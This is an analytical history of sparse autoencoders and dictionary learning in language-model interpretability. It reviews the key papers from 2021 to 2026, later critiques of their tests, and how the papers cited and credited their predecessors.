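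"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of an ordinary one-layer model trained on 100 billion tokens. Its dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 atoms and were trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of the analysis used a dictionary with 4,096 atoms, excluding 168 that never responded and 292 that responded to fewer than one token in a million.

One atom responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which this atom was active. That share was 98% at the atom's strongest activations and 25% at its weakest. No neuron was as specific to Arabic script, and the one that best matched the atom responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

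Bricken and colleagues examined four such atoms closely. For each, they wrote a simple rule that estimates whether a piece of text belongs to the category, and compared the rule's output with the atom's activity. They also trained a second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, and looked for the most similar atom in a dictionary for that model:

| Atom | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with the closest atom in the second model |
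|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (a way of writing data as text) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figure for base64 may reflect a poor rule, because the rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate atom. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged picking these atoms because they were easy to analyse, so they needed other evidence about typical atoms.

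In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), one author scored 162 atoms and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look consistent if one reads only their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for atoms and 0 for neurons. The authors subjectively considered an atom quite interpretable if it scored above 8, while 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis. Claude, Anthropic's language model, also predicted activations from written descriptions much better for atoms than for neurons. When it had to judge which tokens an atom makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

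This is much stronger evidence than Yun and colleagues' own judgements of ten atoms they had picked, but the sample was small and the only scorer was a co-author.

To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captures, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The loss increased by 21% of the amount it increases when the layer is switched off, so they say that the dictionary recovers 79% of the layer's contribution. The dictionary of 131,072 atoms recovered 94.5%. They warned against reading these figures as the share of the layer that people understand, because some atoms aren't interpretable and the last few per cent may require very many features.

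Researchers also intervened on individual atoms. Removing the Arabic atom made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding an atom at a high value while the model generated text produced output that matched the atom's description. The autoencoder is trained only on the neurons' activations, not on the model's predictions, so the atoms' sensible effects on those predictions are evidence that the network uses them.

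Across the two models, the median correlation between an atom and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The comparison slightly favours atoms, because each atom was matched against thousands of candidates and each neuron against only 512. The models had also learned from the same text, which could by itself produce similar atoms. One pair of atoms for the abbreviated name of a scientific journal had an activation correlation of 0.98 but negatively correlated effects on the next token. Bricken and colleagues attributed the negative correlation to noise, since both atoms strongly promoted only the full stop that follows the name.

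Larger dictionaries divided features more finely. The dictionary with 512 atoms had a single atom for base64, and the one with 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues had not expected the model to distinguish these strings from other base64.

### Production models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to residual stream activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the atoms were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. This left the largest with roughly 12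 million working atoms, about 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times the size. Some atoms, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. Changing an atom's activation also steered the model's behaviour in ways that fitted the atom's description. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether it captured the model's computation. In the same year, Gao and colleagues, including Gabriel Goh, who had written about thought vectors in 2016, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4.

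### Comparison with the BERT study

The table compares these papers with Yun and colleagues' work. An asterisk marks an entry with no precedent in the work on images, word vectors and networks described so far.

| | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Sharkey and co-authors, 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Templeton and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT, a transformer* | Own six-layer transformer | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Own one-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model* |
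| Layer | One dictionary for the residual stream at all layers* | MLP neurons | Mainly the residual stream, one layer at a time | MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer |
| Atoms | Unconfirmed, perhaps 532 | Up to roughly 100,000* | 0.5 to 8 times the dimensions | 512 to 131,072 | 1 to 34 million* |
| Data | 40 million vectors | Activations on Wikipedia text | 5 to 50 million vectors | 8 billion vectors* | Amount chosen using scaling laws* |
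| Inference | FISTA | One pass | One pass, tied weights | One pass | One pass |
| Readability test | Authors judged the top 200 words for ten atoms | None | Automated scores against four baselines* | Blind scoring across all activation strengths*, and automated scores | Automated ratings of how well text fits a description |
| Intervention test | Changed the input only | None | Number of edits needed to change an answer* | Removed or fixed atoms, and measured the loss recovered | Steered the model's output |

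Some unmarked entries were new for language models but not for neural networks in general. Goh had changed dictionary atoms in a network that generates faces, and Ruihan Zhang and colleagues had run image classifiers on reconstructed activations. Subramanian and colleagues had used a one-pass encoder on word vectors. Faruqui and colleagues had used blinded human judges, though only on the top-ranked words for each coordinate.

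Most of the caveats about the papers from 2023 onwards concern scale and testing. The value of these papers therefore depends heavily on whether their tests measure what they seem to, and later researchers have challenged several of those tests.

### Readable atoms from random networks

Bricken and colleagues tested whether atoms reflect the training text rather than the model. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the atoms responded to a single token, and the researchers could not interpret most of the others. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

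Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that the difference in scores between trained and randomised networks shrinks as models grow. In Pythia-70M, atoms from the randomised networks scored lower than those from the trained one, much as the shuffled control would suggest, but at 6.9 billion parameters the scores largely overlapped. They tried several ways of randomising the networks, including using the weights Pythia's developers saved before training.

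Their score is a simpler test of descriptions than the one Cunningham and colleagues used. A language model receives a description of an atom and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks show where the atom was active. The single-token atoms that are common in random networks pass this test easily, so a high score need not mean that an autoencoder has found anything abstract.

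Heap and colleagues also trained autoencoders on GloVe word vectors, and on the same vectors after passing them through a small random network. The random network made the vectors easier to code sparsely, which suggests that random layers can add to their input's sparse structure as well as preserve it.

Atoms that look meaningful may be unusually easy to find in language. In text, a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so atoms that respond to rare things tend to look meaningful. In chess, a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

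Heap and colleagues claim only that average readability scores can't show whether autoencoders learn anything from trained models. Their finding weakens the evidence from the 2023 automated scores more than the evidence from interventions, because a random network has no sensible predictions for an atom to change.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also tested the interventions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first repeated the artificial-data experiment under harder conditions. Sharkey and his co-authors had used twice as many features as dimensions, but real autoencoders often assume at least 32 times as many. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others.

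A later experiment with known features tested four newer kinds of autoencoder, but not the plain L1 version from 2022 and 2023. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. The hopeful result of 2022 therefore depended on the conditions of that experiment, and good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features.

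The test is hard because it uses 20 active features, while Ivanitskiy and colleagues' limit for a single ReLU step with 100 neurons and 3,200 features is about 12, ignoring constant factors. Nobody knows whether the features of real models are packed this tightly.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while keeping some parts at or near random values. One version had random atoms that training couldn't change. Another had a fixed random encoder, so only the thresholds and atoms could adapt. In a milder version, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

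The milder version performed similarly to ordinary autoencoders on every test. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary autoencoders, and scored 0.88 on automated readability, compared with 0.90. It did as well or better on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute can be changed without affecting the others.

However, the constraint is looser than it sounds. A unit-length atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly any feature is almost at right angles to a random starting direction, so the atom can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whichever feature it is trained towards. The milder version is therefore better evidence that atoms can score well without pointing exactly at a feature than that random atoms are enough.

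The version with completely fixed atoms is the cleaner test, and it did worse on some measures but not all:

| | Ordinary autoencoder | Fixed random atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 58% |
| RAVEL score | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Accuracy of predicting a label from one atom | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These figures come from two types of autoencoder at several levels of sparsity, but the type and sparsity are the same within each row. Guessing would score 0.50 on the last row. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the tie to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of atoms, a few will match almost any label by chance, and the test picks the best match.

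RAVEL also involves a search, since it trains a mask to choose which atoms to change. A useful edit therefore depends partly on the mask, which may explain why random atoms score as high as they do. Bricken and colleagues described an atom based on the text that activated it, then checked whether its effects matched that description, so they had less freedom to search for a combination that worked. Korznikov and colleagues didn't run that kind of test.

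They describe their paper as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They think a new design that clearly beat the random versions would provide stronger evidence of real features. The earlier criticisms they list include a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. That result casts doubt on whether the features Bricken and colleagues matched across two models are typical.

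### Do the features help with practical tasks?

If an autoencoder separates a model's features, its atoms should make good inputs for a classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared classifiers trained on autoencoder features with classifiers trained directly on activations. The paper used Gemma-2-9B with Google's published dictionaries and repeated the comparison on a Llama model. The classifiers trained on autoencoder features did better on only 2.2% of the datasets.

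These classifiers used the activations for the last token of each text. The autoencoders seemed to do much better when Kantamneni and colleagues took each atom's highest activation anywhere in the text, winning on 19.6% of the datasets. But much of this apparent advantage arose because the classifiers they were compared with still used only the last token. When those classifiers could also combine information from the whole text, using a learned weighting of the tokens, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

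The comparison is fair for detecting a known property. It is less informative about discovering unknown ones, which is why Yun and colleagues preferred dictionary learning to probes. Nobody at Anthropic had thought to look for base64 strings that decode to ordinary text before the dictionary produced an atom for them. A fair test of discovery would have to count such finds and check that they are real, which is harder than measuring accuracy on a list of labels.

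Other researchers have reported good results from classifiers built on autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, compares Kantamneni and colleagues' study with one by Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who used similar published dictionaries but combined tokens differently and used a baseline that looked only at the last token. According to the survey, the results needn't conflict, because the studies also selected features differently and used different classifiers. Existing comparisons don't isolate which of these differences matter, although Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiment shows that the choice of baseline does.

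## How the later papers cited and described their predecessors

No group claimed to have invented sparse dictionary learning. When Conjecture's researchers presented it in December 2022, they cited three works from 1996 to 2003, starting with Olshausen and Field. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, called it a "well-known problem" and cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. Bricken and colleagues described their own problem as "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning". Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, began their history with Mallat and Zhang (1993).

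The groups differ much more in how they treated earlier sparse autoencoders and earlier attempts to apply dictionary learning to language and to trained networks:

| Earlier work | Conjecture, 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Gao and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders from before 2020 | None | None | Subramanian and colleagues; Makhzani and Frey, as work on disentanglement | Makhzani and Frey, from the abstract onwards; three others in related work |
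| Sparse codes for word embeddings | None | None | Five papers in related work | None |
| Goh's 2016 essay | None | None | No discussion by name | Introduction, in a list of work on sparse autoencoders |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | None | Introduction and related work | Related work | Related work, in a list of work on sparse autoencoders |
| Conjecture's report, 2022 | | Introduction, method and related work | Problem setup and related work | Related work |

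### The missing years

Three of the four groups cited little or no work on sparse coding from roughly the same period. Conjecture's references on the subject jump from 2003 to 2022. Cunningham and colleagues' jump from 2006 to 2021, apart from a 2019 theory paper cited in an appendix. Gao and colleagues cite no sparse coding work from between 2014 and 2021 in their related-work section, although they cite Goh's 2016 essay in their introduction.

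Cunningham and colleagues mention that neuroscientists had used sparse coding to understand the visual cortex and that Yun and colleagues had used it on BERT, but they mention no attempts to use it on language in between. Most of the closest precedents come from those years, including the sparse codes for word embeddings, Subramanian and colleagues' autoencoder and the factorisation of image classifiers' activations.

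Cunningham et al. and Gao et al. could easily have found the missing work, because both cite Yun et al.'s paper on BERT. Its introduction says that Faruqui et al., Sanjeev Arora et al. and Zhang et al. had already used dictionary learning on word embeddings. Conjecture's researchers didn't cite the BERT paper, though it wasn't obscure. The blogger credwood was adapting its code when Anthropic had published only work on toy models.

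Cunningham and colleagues wrote that a "limited number of previous works" had learned dictionaries of sparsely active features in pretrained models, "including" the BERT study and Conjecture's report. This is literally true, since few people had done it, "including" leaves room for others, and a table of word embeddings is arguably not a model. But their next sentence says that similar methods had been used "in other domains" and mentions only the visual cortex. Word embeddings were a much closer domain, and Subramanian and colleagues had even used the same kind of autoencoder on them.

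The later papers also leave out early work on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues credit Conjecture's report for the approach, though they cite a 1975 paper for the ReLU function. Sharkey and his co-authors introduce the autoencoder as one of the simplest and most scalable sparse coding methods but give no source for the method. They do cite two 2022 papers on what autoencoders learn, by Whittington and colleagues and by Bricken and others. A reader who followed these citations back would find no sparse autoencoder older than 2022, although Ng's lecture notes date from 2011 and k-sparse autoencoders from 2013.

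Conjecture's researchers had some excuse for the missing citations. They called their post a set of preliminary results, "not intended to be a polished research product", and published it quickly so that others could use the method. Their main finding, that a one-pass encoder recovers known features from artificial data, also doesn't overlap with the work on word embeddings. The omissions matter more for their second experiment, on a transformer, because Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to one.

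Neither rivalry between communities nor ignorance can explain every omission. Yun and colleagues don't cite Olshausen and Field, although Olshausen was one of the paper's four authors. They credit the 2009 FISTA paper for the inference algorithm and the work on word embeddings for the idea, but cite nothing from the 1990s. They also don't cite Subramanian and colleagues.

### Bricken and colleagues' history

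Bricken and colleagues gave the fullest account of the earlier work on language. They said they were building on "a longer tradition of using dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders" on neural networks, and described five papers on word embeddings. Four are the papers by Faruqui, Sanjeev Arora, Subramanian and Zhang, each with colleagues. The fifth, by Panigrahi and colleagues, used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method for sorting words into topics.

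The account also made up for the September 2022 version of *Toy Models of Superposition* omitting this work and the BERT study. Bricken and colleagues still refer readers to that paper's related-work section for the wider background.

Bricken and colleagues say that Sharkey and his co-authors trained sparse autoencoders "on a one-layer transformer", but Conjecture's report describes a six-layer transformer and shows results for its second layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model themselves, so the mistake makes the earlier experiment look more like their own than it was, which doesn't help them. They also say that Sharkey and his co-authors identified a large set of features, but Conjecture's researchers doubted that their settings for the language model were right and listed several ways in which the experiment might have failed.

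Bricken and colleagues placed Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder under a different heading, among architectures that encourage disentanglement. Disentanglement researchers want each dimension of a representation to correspond to one factor, such as the lighting or the pose in a photograph. According to Bricken and colleagues, they usually look for as many factors as there are dimensions, while superposition requires more. That is a fair description of much of the field, but Makhzani and Frey's paper also belongs in the history of the method, because they trained a one-pass encoder and a dictionary of atoms together ten years before Bricken and colleagues.

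The third problem is that Bricken and colleagues are selective about dictionary size. They describe six earlier dictionary learning papers that come up elsewhere in this history:

| Earlier work | Atoms per dimension | Bricken and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | 10 for vectors with 300 dimensions | Linear structure, found with sparse coding |
| Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, 2016 | About 7 | Linear structure, found with sparse coding |
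| Subramanian and colleagues, 2017 | 3.3 | Linear factors, found with a sparse autoencoder |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 3.3 | A similar problem, solved with dictionary learning |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Unconfirmed, perhaps 0.7 | "Undercomplete" |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Well above 1 | "Large (overcomplete)" |

All four word-embedding dictionaries in the table were overcomplete, and Faruqui and colleagues put the word in their title. Bricken and colleagues don't mention that these dictionaries were overcomplete. They comment on the size of only one earlier dictionary, which they call undercomplete, and the next dictionary they mention is Conjecture's. Readers could easily conclude that nobody had learned an overcomplete dictionary for language before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

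### "An undercomplete basis"

Bricken and colleagues described the BERT study in one sentence, writing that Yun and colleagues had used the method on a transformer's residual stream "to find an undercomplete basis of features". Yun and colleagues had written nearly the opposite in that study: "Typically m > d so that the representation is *overcomplete*", where m is the number of atoms and d is the number of dimensions (768 in the version of BERT they used).

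The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because Yun and colleagues were describing the general setup, not the dictionary they trained. The 532 atoms on their website suggest that Bricken and colleagues are right. But Bricken and colleagues gave no number, and the only relevant sentence in the paper they cite suggests the opposite.

They may have known more than the BERT paper says. They thanked Olshausen, who co-wrote that paper, among others, for "detailed comments and feedback". He probably knew the size of the dictionary or could have found out, so he had a chance to correct the word, but the acknowledgment doesn't show whether he read that sentence closely.

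The word "find" is misleading whatever the size was, because researchers choose the number of atoms before training. An undercomplete dictionary for BERT is a setting that Yun and colleagues chose, and is not evidence of how many features BERT has.

Overcompleteness changes the problem. If a dictionary has only the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), every vector in the plane has exactly one code without error. For (1.2, 1.6), that code is 0 and 2. If we add the atom (0, 1), there are infinitely many exact codes, and we need sparsity to choose between them. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had 4,096 atoms for 512 neurons, so an exact code has to satisfy 512 equations with 4,096 unknown weights. With 532 atoms in 768 dimensions, there are more equations than unknowns. If the atoms are linearly independent, a single code has the smallest error, and the sparsity penalty only reduces the number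 of active atoms at some loss of accuracy.

Bricken and colleagues make this argument at length, and they are right that finding the code is much harder in the overcomplete case. But Yun and colleagues used FISTA with an L1 penalty, which works the same way for any dictionary size. Chen and Olshausen, two of Yun's coauthors, had already used it in 2019 with 1,000 atoms for 300-dimensional word embeddings. Yun and colleagues could have trained a larger dictionary for BERT by changing one setting and running the training for longer.

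Whether a dictionary is undercomplete matters more for some claims than for others. It doesn't matter for the claim that dictionary atoms are readable, because Cunningham and colleagues' undercomplete dictionaries were about as readable as their larger ones.

Bricken and colleagues have similar evidence from their smallest dictionary, which had 512 atoms for 512 neurons and which they describe as "not overcomplete". It still had separate atoms for base64, hexadecimal strings and text in capitals. They also used it to show that atoms can trigger one another through the text that the model writes. One atom is active on words in capitals and makes an underscore likely, and another is active on underscores and makes more capitals likely. Together they produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. They chose the small dictionary for these examples because its atoms are simpler, while larger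 dictionaries split each one into several.

Bricken and colleagues' blind scoring and their interventions on the running model don't depend on the word either, and the BERT study has no equivalent.

The claim about superposition depends on the dictionary being overcomplete, because it must have more atoms than dimensions to separate more features than there are dimensions. If Yun and colleagues had used 1,500 atoms, they would have been the first to try this on a transformer, and calling their dictionary "undercomplete" would obscure that precedent. Bricken and colleagues had already acknowledged that they weren't the first by describing Conjecture's dictionary as overcomplete. Conjecture therefore had the most to lose from an earlier precedent, and its report doesn't mention the BERT study.

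A safer description would be that Yun and colleagues used iterative inference to learn one dictionary for all of BERT's layers, and did not publish its size. Cunningham and colleagues gave a description close to this. They called their approach "similar to Yun et al. (2021)", who they said had applied sparse dictionary learning to all the residual stream layers at once. This is accurate but incomplete, and it identifies a real difference between the two papers, since Cunningham and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each layer.

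Yun and colleagues had written that the vector for a word in context is a sparse sum of elementary parts, but none of the later authors credited them with this hypothesis. Cunningham and colleagues derived nearly the same idea from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and mentioned Yun and colleagues' BERT study only for its method. Deriving the idea from the toy models does add a reason why a network would store its features this way.

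### Gao and colleagues' list of sparse autoencoders

Gao and colleagues made a different mistake about the BERT study. They wrote that sparse autoencoders "were applied to language models" and listed four works, beginning with Yun and colleagues. But Yun and colleagues had no encoder and searched for each code with FISTA. Conjecture later replaced this search with a single pass through an encoder, and Gao and colleagues' description obscures that change.

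Gao and colleagues cite Goh's essay in their first sentence, along with three papers from 2023 and 2024, as showing that sparse autoencoders are promising for finding features in language models. But Goh used K-SVD rather than an autoencoder, and one of his main examples was a network for photographs of faces. The citation is especially odd because Goh was an author of both works. He gets credit for an early contribution, but readers can't tell from the sentence what it was.

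Gao and colleagues give the most detailed account of the older history of the four, but it is slightly oversimplified. They say that Mallat and Zhang introduced sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary and that Olshausen and Field "refined the idea" by learning the dictionary from data. Olshausen and Field themselves traced their idea to Field's work on natural scenes and Barlow's on the brain, not to signal processing. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2007 paper by Lee and colleagues as an early sparse autoencoder, although its title describes a "sparse deep belief net", a related but different kind of network.

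Gao and colleagues are much more careful about the details of the method. They credit Makhzani and Frey for the k-sparse autoencoder both in the abstract and where they define it. They slip only once, when they call the activation function "our proposed TopK". They note that Makhzani and Frey had already reported a smaller result of their own paper, on using more active atoms after training than during it. They also credit Nanda and colleagues with finding another result independently.

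In 2024, Taggart proposed an activation function called ProLU for sparse autoencoders. It sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.8 becomes 0 and an input of 2 stays 2, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −1 would turn the 2 into 1. Gao and colleagues point out that Konda and colleagues had published the same function in 2014 as TRec, and Erichson and colleagues had published it in 2019 as JumpReLU. Konda and colleagues were also working on autoencoders.

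Interpretability researchers also had to rediscover a flaw in the L1 penalty. After the two 2023 papers came out, Sharkey commented under Conjecture's report that the penalty would make autoencoders "systematically undershoot" the correct weights, citing results that people had sent him privately. Another reader, who had thought the L1 penalty was exactly right for the job, replied with an example. Suppose an autoencoder with one unit has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess. Guessing 2 gives a loss of 2, while guessing 1.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, so the autoencoder learns to guess too low.

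Gao and colleagues credit Tibshirani with describing this property of the penalty in 1996, in the paper that introduced the LASSO. Statisticians and signal processing researchers had also found remedies, such as choosing the atoms with the penalty and then refitting their weights without it. Gao and colleagues say researchers had proposed this remedy several times, and cite K-SVD from 2006 and the relaxed LASSO from 2007 as examples.

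This is the clearest case I have found in these papers of neglect doing practical harm, though the harm was modest. The L1 penalty's defects were already known in statistics, so anyone familiar with that literature could have expected the problem in 2022. Still, Bricken and colleagues got readable atoms with the plain L1 penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that refitting the weights closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK.

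### Missing credit for tests

Some tests in the later papers also had precedents, though authors are more likely to cite the source of a method than the source of a test. Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model's predictions became. They say they are following prior work, but their references for this go back only to 2023. Ruihan Zhang and colleagues had already run image classifiers on reconstructed activations in 2021.

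To check whether an autoencoder had found the features one would expect, Gao and colleagues took 61 labelled datasets and trained a logistic regression on one atom at a time. They compare this with a 2023 method by Gurnee and colleagues that used neurons. But Yun and colleagues had already trained a logistic regression on a single atom in 2021, to tell the verb "left" from other uses of the word. The newer test is much broader, since it covers many labels and searches the whole dictionary for the best atom, but Yun and colleagues had the basic idea first. Gao and colleagues cite their paper elsewhere.

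Bricken and colleagues missed a different kind of opportunity. They argued that similar features appear in different models, which would suggest that features are more than an artefact of the training method. They compared their atoms with neurons that Anthropic had found in earlier models, atoms that Logan Smith had found in a six-layer transformer, and neurons in a model trained on images and text. One example is an atom for Africa, which predicts places on the continent.

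Bricken and colleagues didn't compare their atoms with those Yun and colleagues had found in BERT, though dozens had been published with examples, including one for African names and one for the possessive "'s". BERT learned to fill in hidden words, while Bricken and colleagues' model learned to predict the next one, so a match between their atoms would have been better evidence than a match between two models trained on the same text. The comparison wouldn't have been easy. Yun and colleagues' labels are sometimes wrong, so a researcher would have had to run both models on the same text and compare activations instead of labels.

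### Who came first in 2022 and 2023

Priority among the newer papers is less clear than their publication dates suggest. When Conjecture published its report, an Anthropic researcher commented that Anthropic had been "working on very similar things", also with autoencoders. Conjecture's researchers had already thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on their work. So when Bricken and colleagues write that others "independently investigated" the approach, they must mean that the projects ran separately, even though the groups had been in contact.

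Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors deserved credit for concentrating on dictionary learning, and especially on sparse autoencoders, when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several options. Sharkey estimated that their report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. That is a short time for a method that two groups went on to use, but it makes sense if Anthropic was already working on the same thing.

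A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the report, still got the order wrong, apparently describing the report as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Someone replied that neither the report nor Cunningham and colleagues' paper could reasonably be called a reproduction, "given their relative timings and contents". The reviewer apologised for the mistake and changed the review, which now says that Anthropic "built on" the report. That may overstate the report's influence, since Anthropic's researchers say they were working in parallel, and nothing in either paper shows that they got the method from Conjecture.

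The groups had close links. Adam Jermyn of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI gave feedback on Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Cunningham and several of his co-authors commented on Anthropic's paper, and Bricken commented on the paper by Gao and colleagues. By May 2024 Cunningham was an author of Anthropic's next paper, by Templeton and colleagues, which opens by referring to the company's result from eight months earlier.

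Apart from Olshausen and Goh, none of the earlier researchers appears in the later papers' author lists or acknowledgments. I suspect this explains much of the citation pattern. The newer groups cited each other often and mostly accurately because they read each other's drafts, but nobody who had worked on sparse word embeddings was there to point out omissions.

### How surveys tell the story

More recent authors usually give a longer history. Barez and colleagues begin with Barlow in 1961. Klindt and colleagues begin with Ritter and Kohonen's 1989 study of word statistics, so their history includes work on language from the start. Gao and colleagues start their history in 1993 and do not include sparse codes for words.

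Some short retellings are still misleading. Heap and colleagues, for example, give Olshausen and Field too much credit when they say the pair had discovered superposition under another name.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes AI safety researchers as having "imported" dictionary learning from applied mathematics. This is accurate for Conjecture's researchers, who read about superposition in Anthropic's paper, looked for a method that could find more features than dimensions, and took one from the classical literature. Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer, but they came to it through the work on word embeddings.
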